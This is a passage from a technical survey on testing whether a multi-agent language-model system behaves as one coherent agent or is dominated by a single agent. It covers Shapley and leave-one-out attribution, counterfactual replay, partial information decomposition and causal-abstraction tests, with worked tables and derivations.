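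An autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in 93% of runs, an avoidant chair in 2%, and a chair with no assigned personality in 57%. In a smaller test on ten of the cases, running the chair and deputy on a different model with the same instructions moved these rates by only 3 to 20 points. A tester who replaced only the model would have greatly underestimated how much depended on the chair.

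Some of this effect came directly from the instructions, which gave the avoidant chair a preference against operating. But when the instructions described only personality, without mentioning treatment, the autocratic and avoidant chairs still showed 57% and 76% of their original effects. The chairs mostly changed the timing of surgery, since 88% to 100% of rulings still planned it at some point. The deputy's instructions also changed, so the experiment does not isolate the chair's influence.

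A one-sided chair also made the department look more reliable. All three runs agreed in 50% of cases with the neutral chair, and in 85% to 90% with the autocratic or avoidant chair. But if a chair gives nearly the same ruling every time, its runs will mostly agree whatever the case, and Bai and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce agreement in 81% to 86% of cases. Agreement between repeated runs differs from coherence among choices, but one dominant agent can produce either.

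A tester should therefore change the occupant's instructions as well as its model. Lu and colleagues rewrote instructions to improve the team's performance, so their results do not show what would happen if an agent's goals were reversed.

### Agents that cover for each other

Removing agents one at a time can make useful agents appear to contribute little. The WorkBench teams had two identical agents for customer records and email, so when one was removed, the other could do its work. When agents were removed in the arrangements without an orchestrator, the correlations between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings were only 0.10 and 0.50. Agreement was usually better elsewhere. *Compositional RL* (2026) found a correlation of 0.66 between leave-one-out and Shapley values on teams of four specialized models, and the leave-one-out values were nearly always lower.

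Testing agents one at a time could miss two agents that jointly control a system's output. Suppose a system recommends supplier x whenever A or B wants it. Both want x, and the other three agents want y. If the tester reverses only A's preference or only B's, the system still recommends x, so leave-one-out assigns no effect to either agent. Reversing both preferences changes the recommendation to y, and the Shapley value assigns half of that change to each.

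Leave-one-out can also count one effect twice. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible. When Shah planted such a failure in a simulation, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

### Judging from the log

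For PlanCraft, removing every set of agents cost about $705 per run across the four arrangements, while using a model as a judge to predict the results cost about $27. The judge used the log to predict whether the team would still have succeeded if certain agents had been ignored.

These predictions were poor. On PlanCraft, they disagreed with the actual result in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the judge expected success and the team failed. In centralized PlanCraft systems, every judge's estimates of success rates were less accurate than guessing the true average each time. The estimates still ranked the sets of agents roughly correctly there, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80, but in hybrid systems these correlations were close to zero. Using a stronger judge, giving it a detailed rubric, or having it revise its answer did not reliably help. A model that reads a log and names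 the real decision-maker could easily make similar mistakes.

Other methods also work from logs. *BLADE* (2026) identifies the agent responsible for a failed run with an average accuracy of 66.8%, slightly better than the seven methods it was compared with.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a model to trace the ideas in a final answer back to the agents that supplied or developed them, and calculate Shapley values from those links. In a three-agent medical system, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every combination of agents, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.814. However, an agent can decide the outcome without supplying any of the ideas. If agent A picks agent B's argument because it supports what A already wanted, this method could give B much of the credit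 for A's decision.

### Re-running from a chosen message

Even a real removal may not measure what the tester wants, because deleting an agent changes what later agents read, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State*. If an orchestrator expects five reports and receives four, the gap itself may change its decision. The comparison then measures the value of the fifth agent's presence, which can differ from the value of what it wrote. Chen and colleagues prove that running more trials does not remove this difference.

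They measured the difference in a three-agent mathematics workflow by deleting the first agent's plan at 150 decision points. In the 52 cases where the plan seemed to matter most, the difference in success averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of the cases ranged from −0.08 to +0.19. With so few runs per case, some of that spread is due to chance. Even so, removal could give a fair average over many tasks and still mislead about a particular decision.

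Their alternative keeps every agent in place and changes one message:

1. Restore the record of the run up to the message.
2. Have the same agent write several alternative messages.
3. Insert each alternative and let the rest of the team finish the task several times.
4. Compare the average score after each alternative with the average after the others.

Apart from random variation, the result is exact if the record includes everything that affects the rest of the run, such as tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. Restoring the text would not be enough if, for example, an agent had already emailed the supplier.

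Chen and colleagues tested the method on a two-agent team. They ran the task to completion four times for each alternative and compared the resulting rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. The correlation was 0.69, nearly as high as the 0.73 between two such references. For a model trained to predict the values, the correlation was only 0.29.

The same procedure could show at which of the six points described earlier an orchestrator settles the outcome. For example, a tester could rewrite A's division of the task and see whether the recommendation changes. But if A always prefers x, every alternative message it writes may favour x, and the system may recommend x every time. A's messages would then seem to have no effect even if A were a dictator. To avoid this, the tester has to write a message that favours y, or reverse A's preference before asking it for alternatives.

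Shah's software allows either approach, because it can force a particular action or request a new one. It can also swap the model from a chosen step onward. If an early swap changes the recommendation but a later one does not, the decision was probably settled between the two steps. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with a suggested correction, then executes the later steps or, where it can't, predicts them. The predicted results may have the same problem as the judges' imagined removals.

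### Scoring coherence and preferences

Nearly all this work measures success at a task. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys several of these methods, including Shah's and Chen and colleagues', and describes each as measuring a change in whether the agents achieve their goal. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values to set each agent's reward in training, but neither approach measures whose preference prevailed.

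The formulas would also work for other scores, because v(S) can be any number a tester can calculate from a run. Changing the score can greatly change the results. Lu and colleagues replaced agents in a medical team and scored the team on diagnosis and medical ethics, and the agents' rankings nearly reversed between the two scores. Replacing the specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement from replacing any agent.

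The useful scores for the dictator confound are how often the group's choices are free of cycles and how often a given agent's preference prevails. Suppose five agents independently rank three equally good suppliers at random. The group compares the suppliers in pairs, and either agent A dictates or all five vote. The table shows the leave-one-out effects of replacing one agent, in percentage points.

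| New agent | Score | A dictates, replace A | A dictates, replace B | All vote, replace any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the same ranking | any of those below | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| has the reverse ranking | the group gives an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| has the reverse ranking | the old agent's preference prevails on a given pair | −100 | 0 | −37.5 |
| chooses by coin toss | the group's choices have no cycle | −25 | 0 | −3.8 |

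The first two rows show that replacing even a dictator can have no effect, either because the new agent has the same preference or because the score measures only whether the group answers. If the new agent ranks the options in the reverse of A's order and the score measures whose preference prevails, the effect of replacing A equals A's influence in a contested trial, with the opposite sign.

The last row shows which agents the group's coherence depends on. If A dictates, replacing A with an agent that chooses by coin toss produces cycles in a quarter of profiles, while replacing anyone else has no effect. If all five vote, replacing any one of them raises the rate of cycles from 6.9% to 10.8%. The normalized entropy of these effects is 0 under the dictatorship and 1 under the vote.

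Small effects on coherence take many trials to detect. A tester would need about 860 profiles for each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 6.9% to 10.8% at the usual 5% significance level. Replacing a perfectly coherent dictator with the coin-tossing agent would be much easier to detect, because there would be a 96% chance of at least one cycle in 11 profiles.

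## Tests of the system as a whole

Contested trials, ablation and replacement test one agent at a time, while two other methods test the whole system for signs of unity. Information decomposition measures how much of the system's behaviour an observer could predict only by looking at several agents together. Causal abstraction checks whether a model with a single agent predicts how the system responds to changes. A system run by a dictator that ignores the other agents would fail the first test but pass the second perfectly.

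### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The information that agent A's vote carries about the system's output, Y, is the average amount by which learning A's vote reduces an observer's uncertainty about Y. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that A and B carry about Y into four parts:

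- information unique to A, which only A's vote provides
- information unique to B
- redundant information, which either vote provides alone
- synergistic information, which only the two votes together provide.

Standard information theory gives the total for both agents and the amount for each alone:

$$I(A,B;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_A + \text{Un}_B + \text{Syn}$$

$$I(A;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_A \qquad I(B;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_B$$

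These are three equations with four unknowns, so one of the parts needs its own definition. The minimum-information definition sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). The table applies this definition to agents that vote by coin toss. Their votes are independent except in the second row.

| The output | Total | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
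| copies A's vote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| copies both votes, which are always identical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| is yes exactly when the votes differ (exclusive-or) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| is yes exactly when both votes are yes (AND) | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The supplier system would use the AND rule if A alone judged whether the supplier will miss its deadline and B alone judged the damage. The output would be yes a quarter of the time, which gives an observer 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The output is no whenever A votes no and depends on B's coin toss when A votes yes, so learning A's vote leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average. A's vote therefore provides 0.311 bits of information about the output. B's vote provides the same amount, so under the definition 0.311 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.5 are synergistic.

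The votes here are redundant even though they are independent, because a no from either agent settles the answer. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) calls this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the rule and not from any similarity between the votes.

### What a dictator looks like

A dictator's influence shows up entirely as unique information only if the other agents' votes are independent of the dictator's. Suppose A dictates and B agrees with A 90% of the time, perhaps because they share a base model. B's vote then carries 0.53 bits of information about the output even though it has no effect. The decomposition counts that information as redundant and only 0.47 bits as unique to A. If B always agrees with A, the whole bit is redundant, and the tester can't tell from the figures which of them decides. The tester therefore needs contested trials, with each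 agent's preference assigned independently.

The next table compares four rules for five agents that vote by independent coin tosses. Under the minimum-information definition, synergy is the information that the most informative single vote does not provide.

| Rule | Information in the most informative vote | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| A dictates | 1 | 0 |
| A has three votes, four needed | 0.66 | 0.34 |
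| Majority | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Parity (yes if an odd number vote yes) | 0 | 1 |

In such a trial, any real synergy rules out a dictator but not a near-dictator. When A has three votes, the outcome matches A's choice in 94% of profiles, yet a third of the information is still synergistic.

A complete decomposition quickly becomes impractical, growing from 18 parts for three agents to 7,579 for five, so researchers usually analyse pairs or triplets. Analysing only these small groups can miss synergy altogether. For example, if five agents decide by parity, even four of their votes together carry no information about the output.

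### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used information decomposition to look for integration in groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent named a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents then learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many agents there were. If they all responded to "too high" with the same cut, the total would fall too far and then swing back and forth, so to succeed they generally had to respond differently from one another.

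Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

One of Riedl's measures was the synergy between pairs of agents, meaning how much their current guesses jointly revealed about their next guesses that neither revealed alone. Another measure concerned the whole group:

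$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here V<sub>t</sub> is the amount by which the group's total missed the target in round t, and X<sub>k,t</sub> is agent k's guess. A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even when the information in each guess is added together.

Short records can produce synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes stable differences between the agents. Shuffling blocks of rounds breaks the connection between the agents' earlier and later behavior.

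Both measures exceeded their shuffled baselines overall. On the pair measure, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups with the third prompt passed individually. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% did, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. However, a test combining all the groups' results was highly significant, and the typical score was above its baseline with every prompt.

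The third prompt had the clearest effect on coordination. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only in groups given this prompt. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair provided almost no extra information, so the agents seem to have been aligned in pairs rather than in a more complex pattern. Stable differences between agents were also most common with this prompt. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn multi-agent systems "from mere aggregates to higher-order collectives".

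Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups that had more of both in the first ten rounds succeeded more often. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and contribute different things. In repeat experiments with four other models, Llama-3.1-8B solved the task at most 14% of the time and showed only patchy evidence of synergy. The other three succeeded in 51% to 75% of games and showed stronger evidence of synergy.

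The choice of baseline can change which groups appear to have synergy. When Riedl divided the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed the pair test and the groups with the third prompt failed. When Riedl instead removed the behaviour expected of agents searching for the number independently, only the groups with the third prompt passed (p = 0.025). The second baseline is more relevant to group agency because it excludes patterns that need no coordination. But a p-value of 0.025 from one of many analyses is modest evidence.

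The game could not have had a dictator, since the total gives every guess equal weight. If only A's guess counted, the group's error would carry exactly the same information as A's guess, and these two terms would cancel in the formula for S. Subtracting the other agents' terms could then only leave the score at zero or below, so a reliably positive score rules out a dictator. A negative score does not indicate one, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that carries it. If ten clones each carried the same half a bit about the next error, the group would score 0.5 − 5 = −4.5.

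### Synergy without group agency

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. By this standard, clones do not form an emergent group because they provide only redundant information. A system run by a dictator that ignores everyone else is not emergent either. However, a system can have plenty of synergy without being a group agent.

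A system can show synergy without being rational. Suppose two agents answer the supplier questions by exclusive-or, so that the system accepts a claim exactly when they disagree. On each of the first two questions, all the information is synergistic, but the system rejects every claim that both agents accept. If the agents' opinions on those two questions are coin tosses, the system's three answers contradict each other in 37.5% of profiles. If one consistent agent dictated the answers instead, the system would have no synergy and would never contradict itself.

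Synergy also doesn't show where the system combines its information. Suppose an orchestrator, O, reads reports from B and C. If O wants to switch suppliers, it recommends switching when at least one report is favourable. Otherwise, it requires both to be favourable. The result always matches a majority vote among O, B and C, so the decomposition is the same as for a vote, with 0.19 bits in each agent's input and 0.81 bits of synergy. O is not a dictator, because B and C can together overrule it. But O does all the combining, and B and C might not know they belong to a group.

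Even a system in which only one agent's preferences matter can have synergy. Suppose A decides every recommendation but gives one only when a worker asks, which happens half the time, so the output can be yes, no or nothing. Under the minimum-information definition, A's preference and the worker's request provide half a bit of synergy, although the worker has no effect on what A recommends. Similarly, when an AI system's prompting leads a person to express knowledge they already had, Riedl and Rosas count the resulting information as synergistic because it appeared only through the interaction.

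The result also depends on what the tester treats as the parts. Riedl and Rosas describe research that found synergy inside single language models, especially between components in their middle layers. Removing the most synergistic components harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. A dictator that runs on one model would presumably have this kind of synergy too, so to learn about the group, the tester has to treat each agent as one part.

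Riedl and Rosas accept that theory does not determine the right parts, outcome or timescale. They also warn that correlations alone do not justify causal claims, and recommend randomly changing something about the system, such as its prompts. Riedl's experiment randomly varied the prompts, so it can show that a prompt changed the synergy. To find out whether one agent decides for the group, researchers would need to randomly vary the agents' preferences.

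### Disagreement over definitions

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches to measuring synergy and reports no consensus on which is best. Researchers have proposed many properties that a good definition should have, but several theorems show that no definition can have them all.

Even the AND rule has several possible values for its synergy:

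| Definition of synergy | Synergy in the AND rule |
|---|---|
| Minimum-information | 0.5 |
| What someone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either vote | 0.311 |
| The total minus the sum of what each vote provides | 0.189 |

Riedl and Rosas explain the second value. Announcing only whether A and B agree reveals nothing about either agent's vote. If the agents disagree, the output must be no, and if they agree, it is equally likely to be yes or no. The announcement therefore reduces uncertainty about the output from 0.811 bits to an average of 0.5 bits, which means it provides 0.311 bits of information.

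The third value appears in *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011), which assumed that independent votes cannot be redundant and so treated 0.311 bits as unique to each agent. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), Griffith and Koch rejected that assumption as an error and put the synergy between 0.270 and 0.5 bits under their own definition.

The minimum-information definition compares amounts of information without checking their content, which is its most serious problem for the dictator confound. Suppose agent A decides whether the supplier will miss its deadline, agent B decides whether the damage would be serious, and the output is the pair of answers. Intuitively, each agent provides one unique bit. But because the amounts are equal, the definition gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Griffith and Koch call a result like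 this "palpably strange". A tester who relied on it could mistake two separate dictators for an integrated group.

The problem could affect Riedl's pair measure, whose outcome is also a pair, the next guesses of two agents. Two agents that ignored each other and repeated their own last guesses could score up to one bit of synergy. One way to guard against this is to compare the groups to agents that search independently. Riedl and Rosas also recommend first checking the software on examples with known answers, including one in which two sources each determine a separate bit, and repeating the analysis with a different kind of definition.

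### Predicting a group as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues turn the behavioural view of agency into a test based on interventions. They describe the system as a causal game, which is a model of cause and effect that includes the agents' decisions and goals. They then look for a simpler game in which one agent takes the place of several. The procedure is:

1. Change something in the detailed game, such as one agent's goal.
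2. Translate this into a change in the simpler game, such as a change in the group's goal.
3. Work out what happens in each game.
4. Check that the results match, and repeat for the other changes of interest.

If the results always match, the simpler game is a causal abstraction of the detailed one, and the group counts as an agent. This test is harder to pass than a coherence test because the one-agent model has to predict what the group will do after its members or circumstances change.

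Their first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at reward. Suppose the first action brings a reward 30% of the time and the second 60%. The critic learns these figures and the actor chooses the second action. If an experimenter raises the first figure to 80%, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to the first action. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent that maximizes reward would respond to every such change as this system does.

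The actor chooses every action in this example, but it does not have the system's goal by itself. So a part that makes all the final choices is not necessarily the source of the system's goal. The proof does not cover tampering with the critic, which the one-agent model leaves out. If someone made the critic overrate the first action, the actor would choose it even when the second brought more reward.

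Another of their examples shows that agents with the same goal may still not form one agent. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. They can get stuck on 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 twice, so the one-agent model does not fit a pair stuck on 0. The model would fit if one of the two agents made both choices, so a dictatorship can pass this test where two equals with the same goal fail.

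Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, if the parts of a system never adjust to changes elsewhere, the whole is not an agent in any informative sense. This result could rule out a dictator that recommends the same supplier whatever happens, but not one that responds to prices and delivery times.

### A simulation with 1,000 voters

To test groups that fit the one-agent model only approximately, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and loses from the world's total. If q is the country's pollution and Q is the world's, citizen i's utility is

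$$U_i = a_i q - b_i q^2 - d_i Q^2$$

The numbers a<sub>i</sub>, b<sub>i</sub> and d<sub>i</sub> differ between citizens. The experimenters intervened by lowering citizens' values of a<sub>i</sub>, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. They then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with a utility of the same form:

$$U = Aq - Bq^2 - DQ^2$$

The experimenters trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the country's, then tested it on another 500. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention levels.

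The tests used three voting systems. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) system, citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, and payments between citizens make honest reporting worthwhile. In median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. In the random dictator system, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting system | Improvement over the baseline | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model |
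|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median voting | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

These percentages do not measure how close each country is to being an agent. Under VCG, the country's total utility has exactly the form of the one-agent model, so in theory the model should fit perfectly. The missing 5% comes from the network's imperfect learning.

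The test is also easy to pass for any voting system that does not involve chance. An agent with the country's utility function would choose

$$q = \frac{A}{2B} - \frac{D}{B}Q$$

For any observed pollution levels, we can solve this equation for A/B, so some translation from the citizens' preferences to the countries' will always reproduce the results, however strange the voting system. The low error for median voting shows that the network could learn such a translation from 1,000 examples. This is informative, but it doesn't show that the country has a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues say that any further limits on the translation must come from the context. A natural limit would be to require the country's preferences to be a simple combination of its citizens'.

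### Why a fixed dictator would pass

The one-agent model failed on the random dictator because it had no information about which citizen had been chosen, so the poor result does not show that the test can detect dictatorships. Jørgensen and colleagues did not test a country in which the same citizen always decides. The derivation below is not in their paper but follows from their equations.

Suppose citizen k always decides, and an intervention lowers k's value of a by λ<sub>k</sub>. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes

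$$(a_k - \lambda_k)q - b_k q^2 - d_k Q^2$$

This is the country's utility function with A = a<sub>k</sub> − λ<sub>k</sub>, B = b<sub>k</sub> and D = d<sub>k</sub>. If every country has a fixed dictator, the one-agent model gives exactly the right pollution levels after every intervention. It also needs no strange translation, because the country's goal is citizen k's goal. A neural network might still make errors while learning this, as it did for VCG.

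The difference between a fixed dictatorship and VCG lies in the translation. Under VCG, A, B and D are sums over all the citizens:

$$\frac{A}{B} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \lambda_i)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Under VCG, lowering any citizen's a by a given amount therefore has the same effect on the country. Under the dictatorship, A/B = (a<sub>k</sub> − λ<sub>k</sub>)/b<sub>k</sub>, so the other citizens have no effect. Suppose a country has five citizens, each with a = 0.5 and b = 2. Both systems start with A/B = 0.25. If one citizen's a falls to 0.4, VCG gives 0.24 whoever that citizen is. The dictatorship gives 0.20 if the citizen is the dictator and 0.25 otherwise.

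If a falls to 0.4 for all five citizens, both systems give 0.20, so an intervention that affects everyone equally cannot show who decides. The simulated interventions were fairly close to uniform within each country, because each country had its own average and the citizens' values varied around it. Given the distributions the experimenters used, the changes for two citizens of the same country have a correlation of about 0.85. A network trained on such data could predict a dictator's country quite well from the average change, and its learned translation might appear to depend on many citizens. A tester has to change one citizen's preferences at a time to expose the dictator.

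### Checking whose goal it is

The same check could work for language-model agents. Suppose a system of five agents chooses between suppliers that differ in price and delivery time. The tester first tells each agent that a day's delay would cost its department €100, and uses the system's choices to estimate how much the group would pay to avoid a day's delay. The tester then raises the figure to €200 for some of the agents and repeats the estimate.

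| Agents told €200 | Group uses the average | Agents vote on each pair of suppliers | A dictates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €120 | €100 | €200 |
| B | €120 | €100 | €100 |
| B, C and D | €160 | €200 | €100 |
| all five | €200 | €200 | €200 |

Every cell in the table describes a perfectly coherent group that acts as if it had one goal. When the agents vote, the group's choices match those of the agent with the middle figure, so the group's preferences cannot form a cycle. A one-agent model would predict the system's choices under all three rules, and the rules can be distinguished only by how the group's figure responds to the agents' figures.

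If the agents start with different figures, small changes to those figures can make the middle agent in a vote look like a dictator, so the tester needs to make changes large enough to alter the order of the agents.

The check is harder to interpret if A listens to the other agents. If B persuades A that delays are expensive, changing B's figure will affect the group even though A makes every decision. The tester could repeat the trial without letting A read B's messages. If B's effect then disappears, B had been influencing the group through A.
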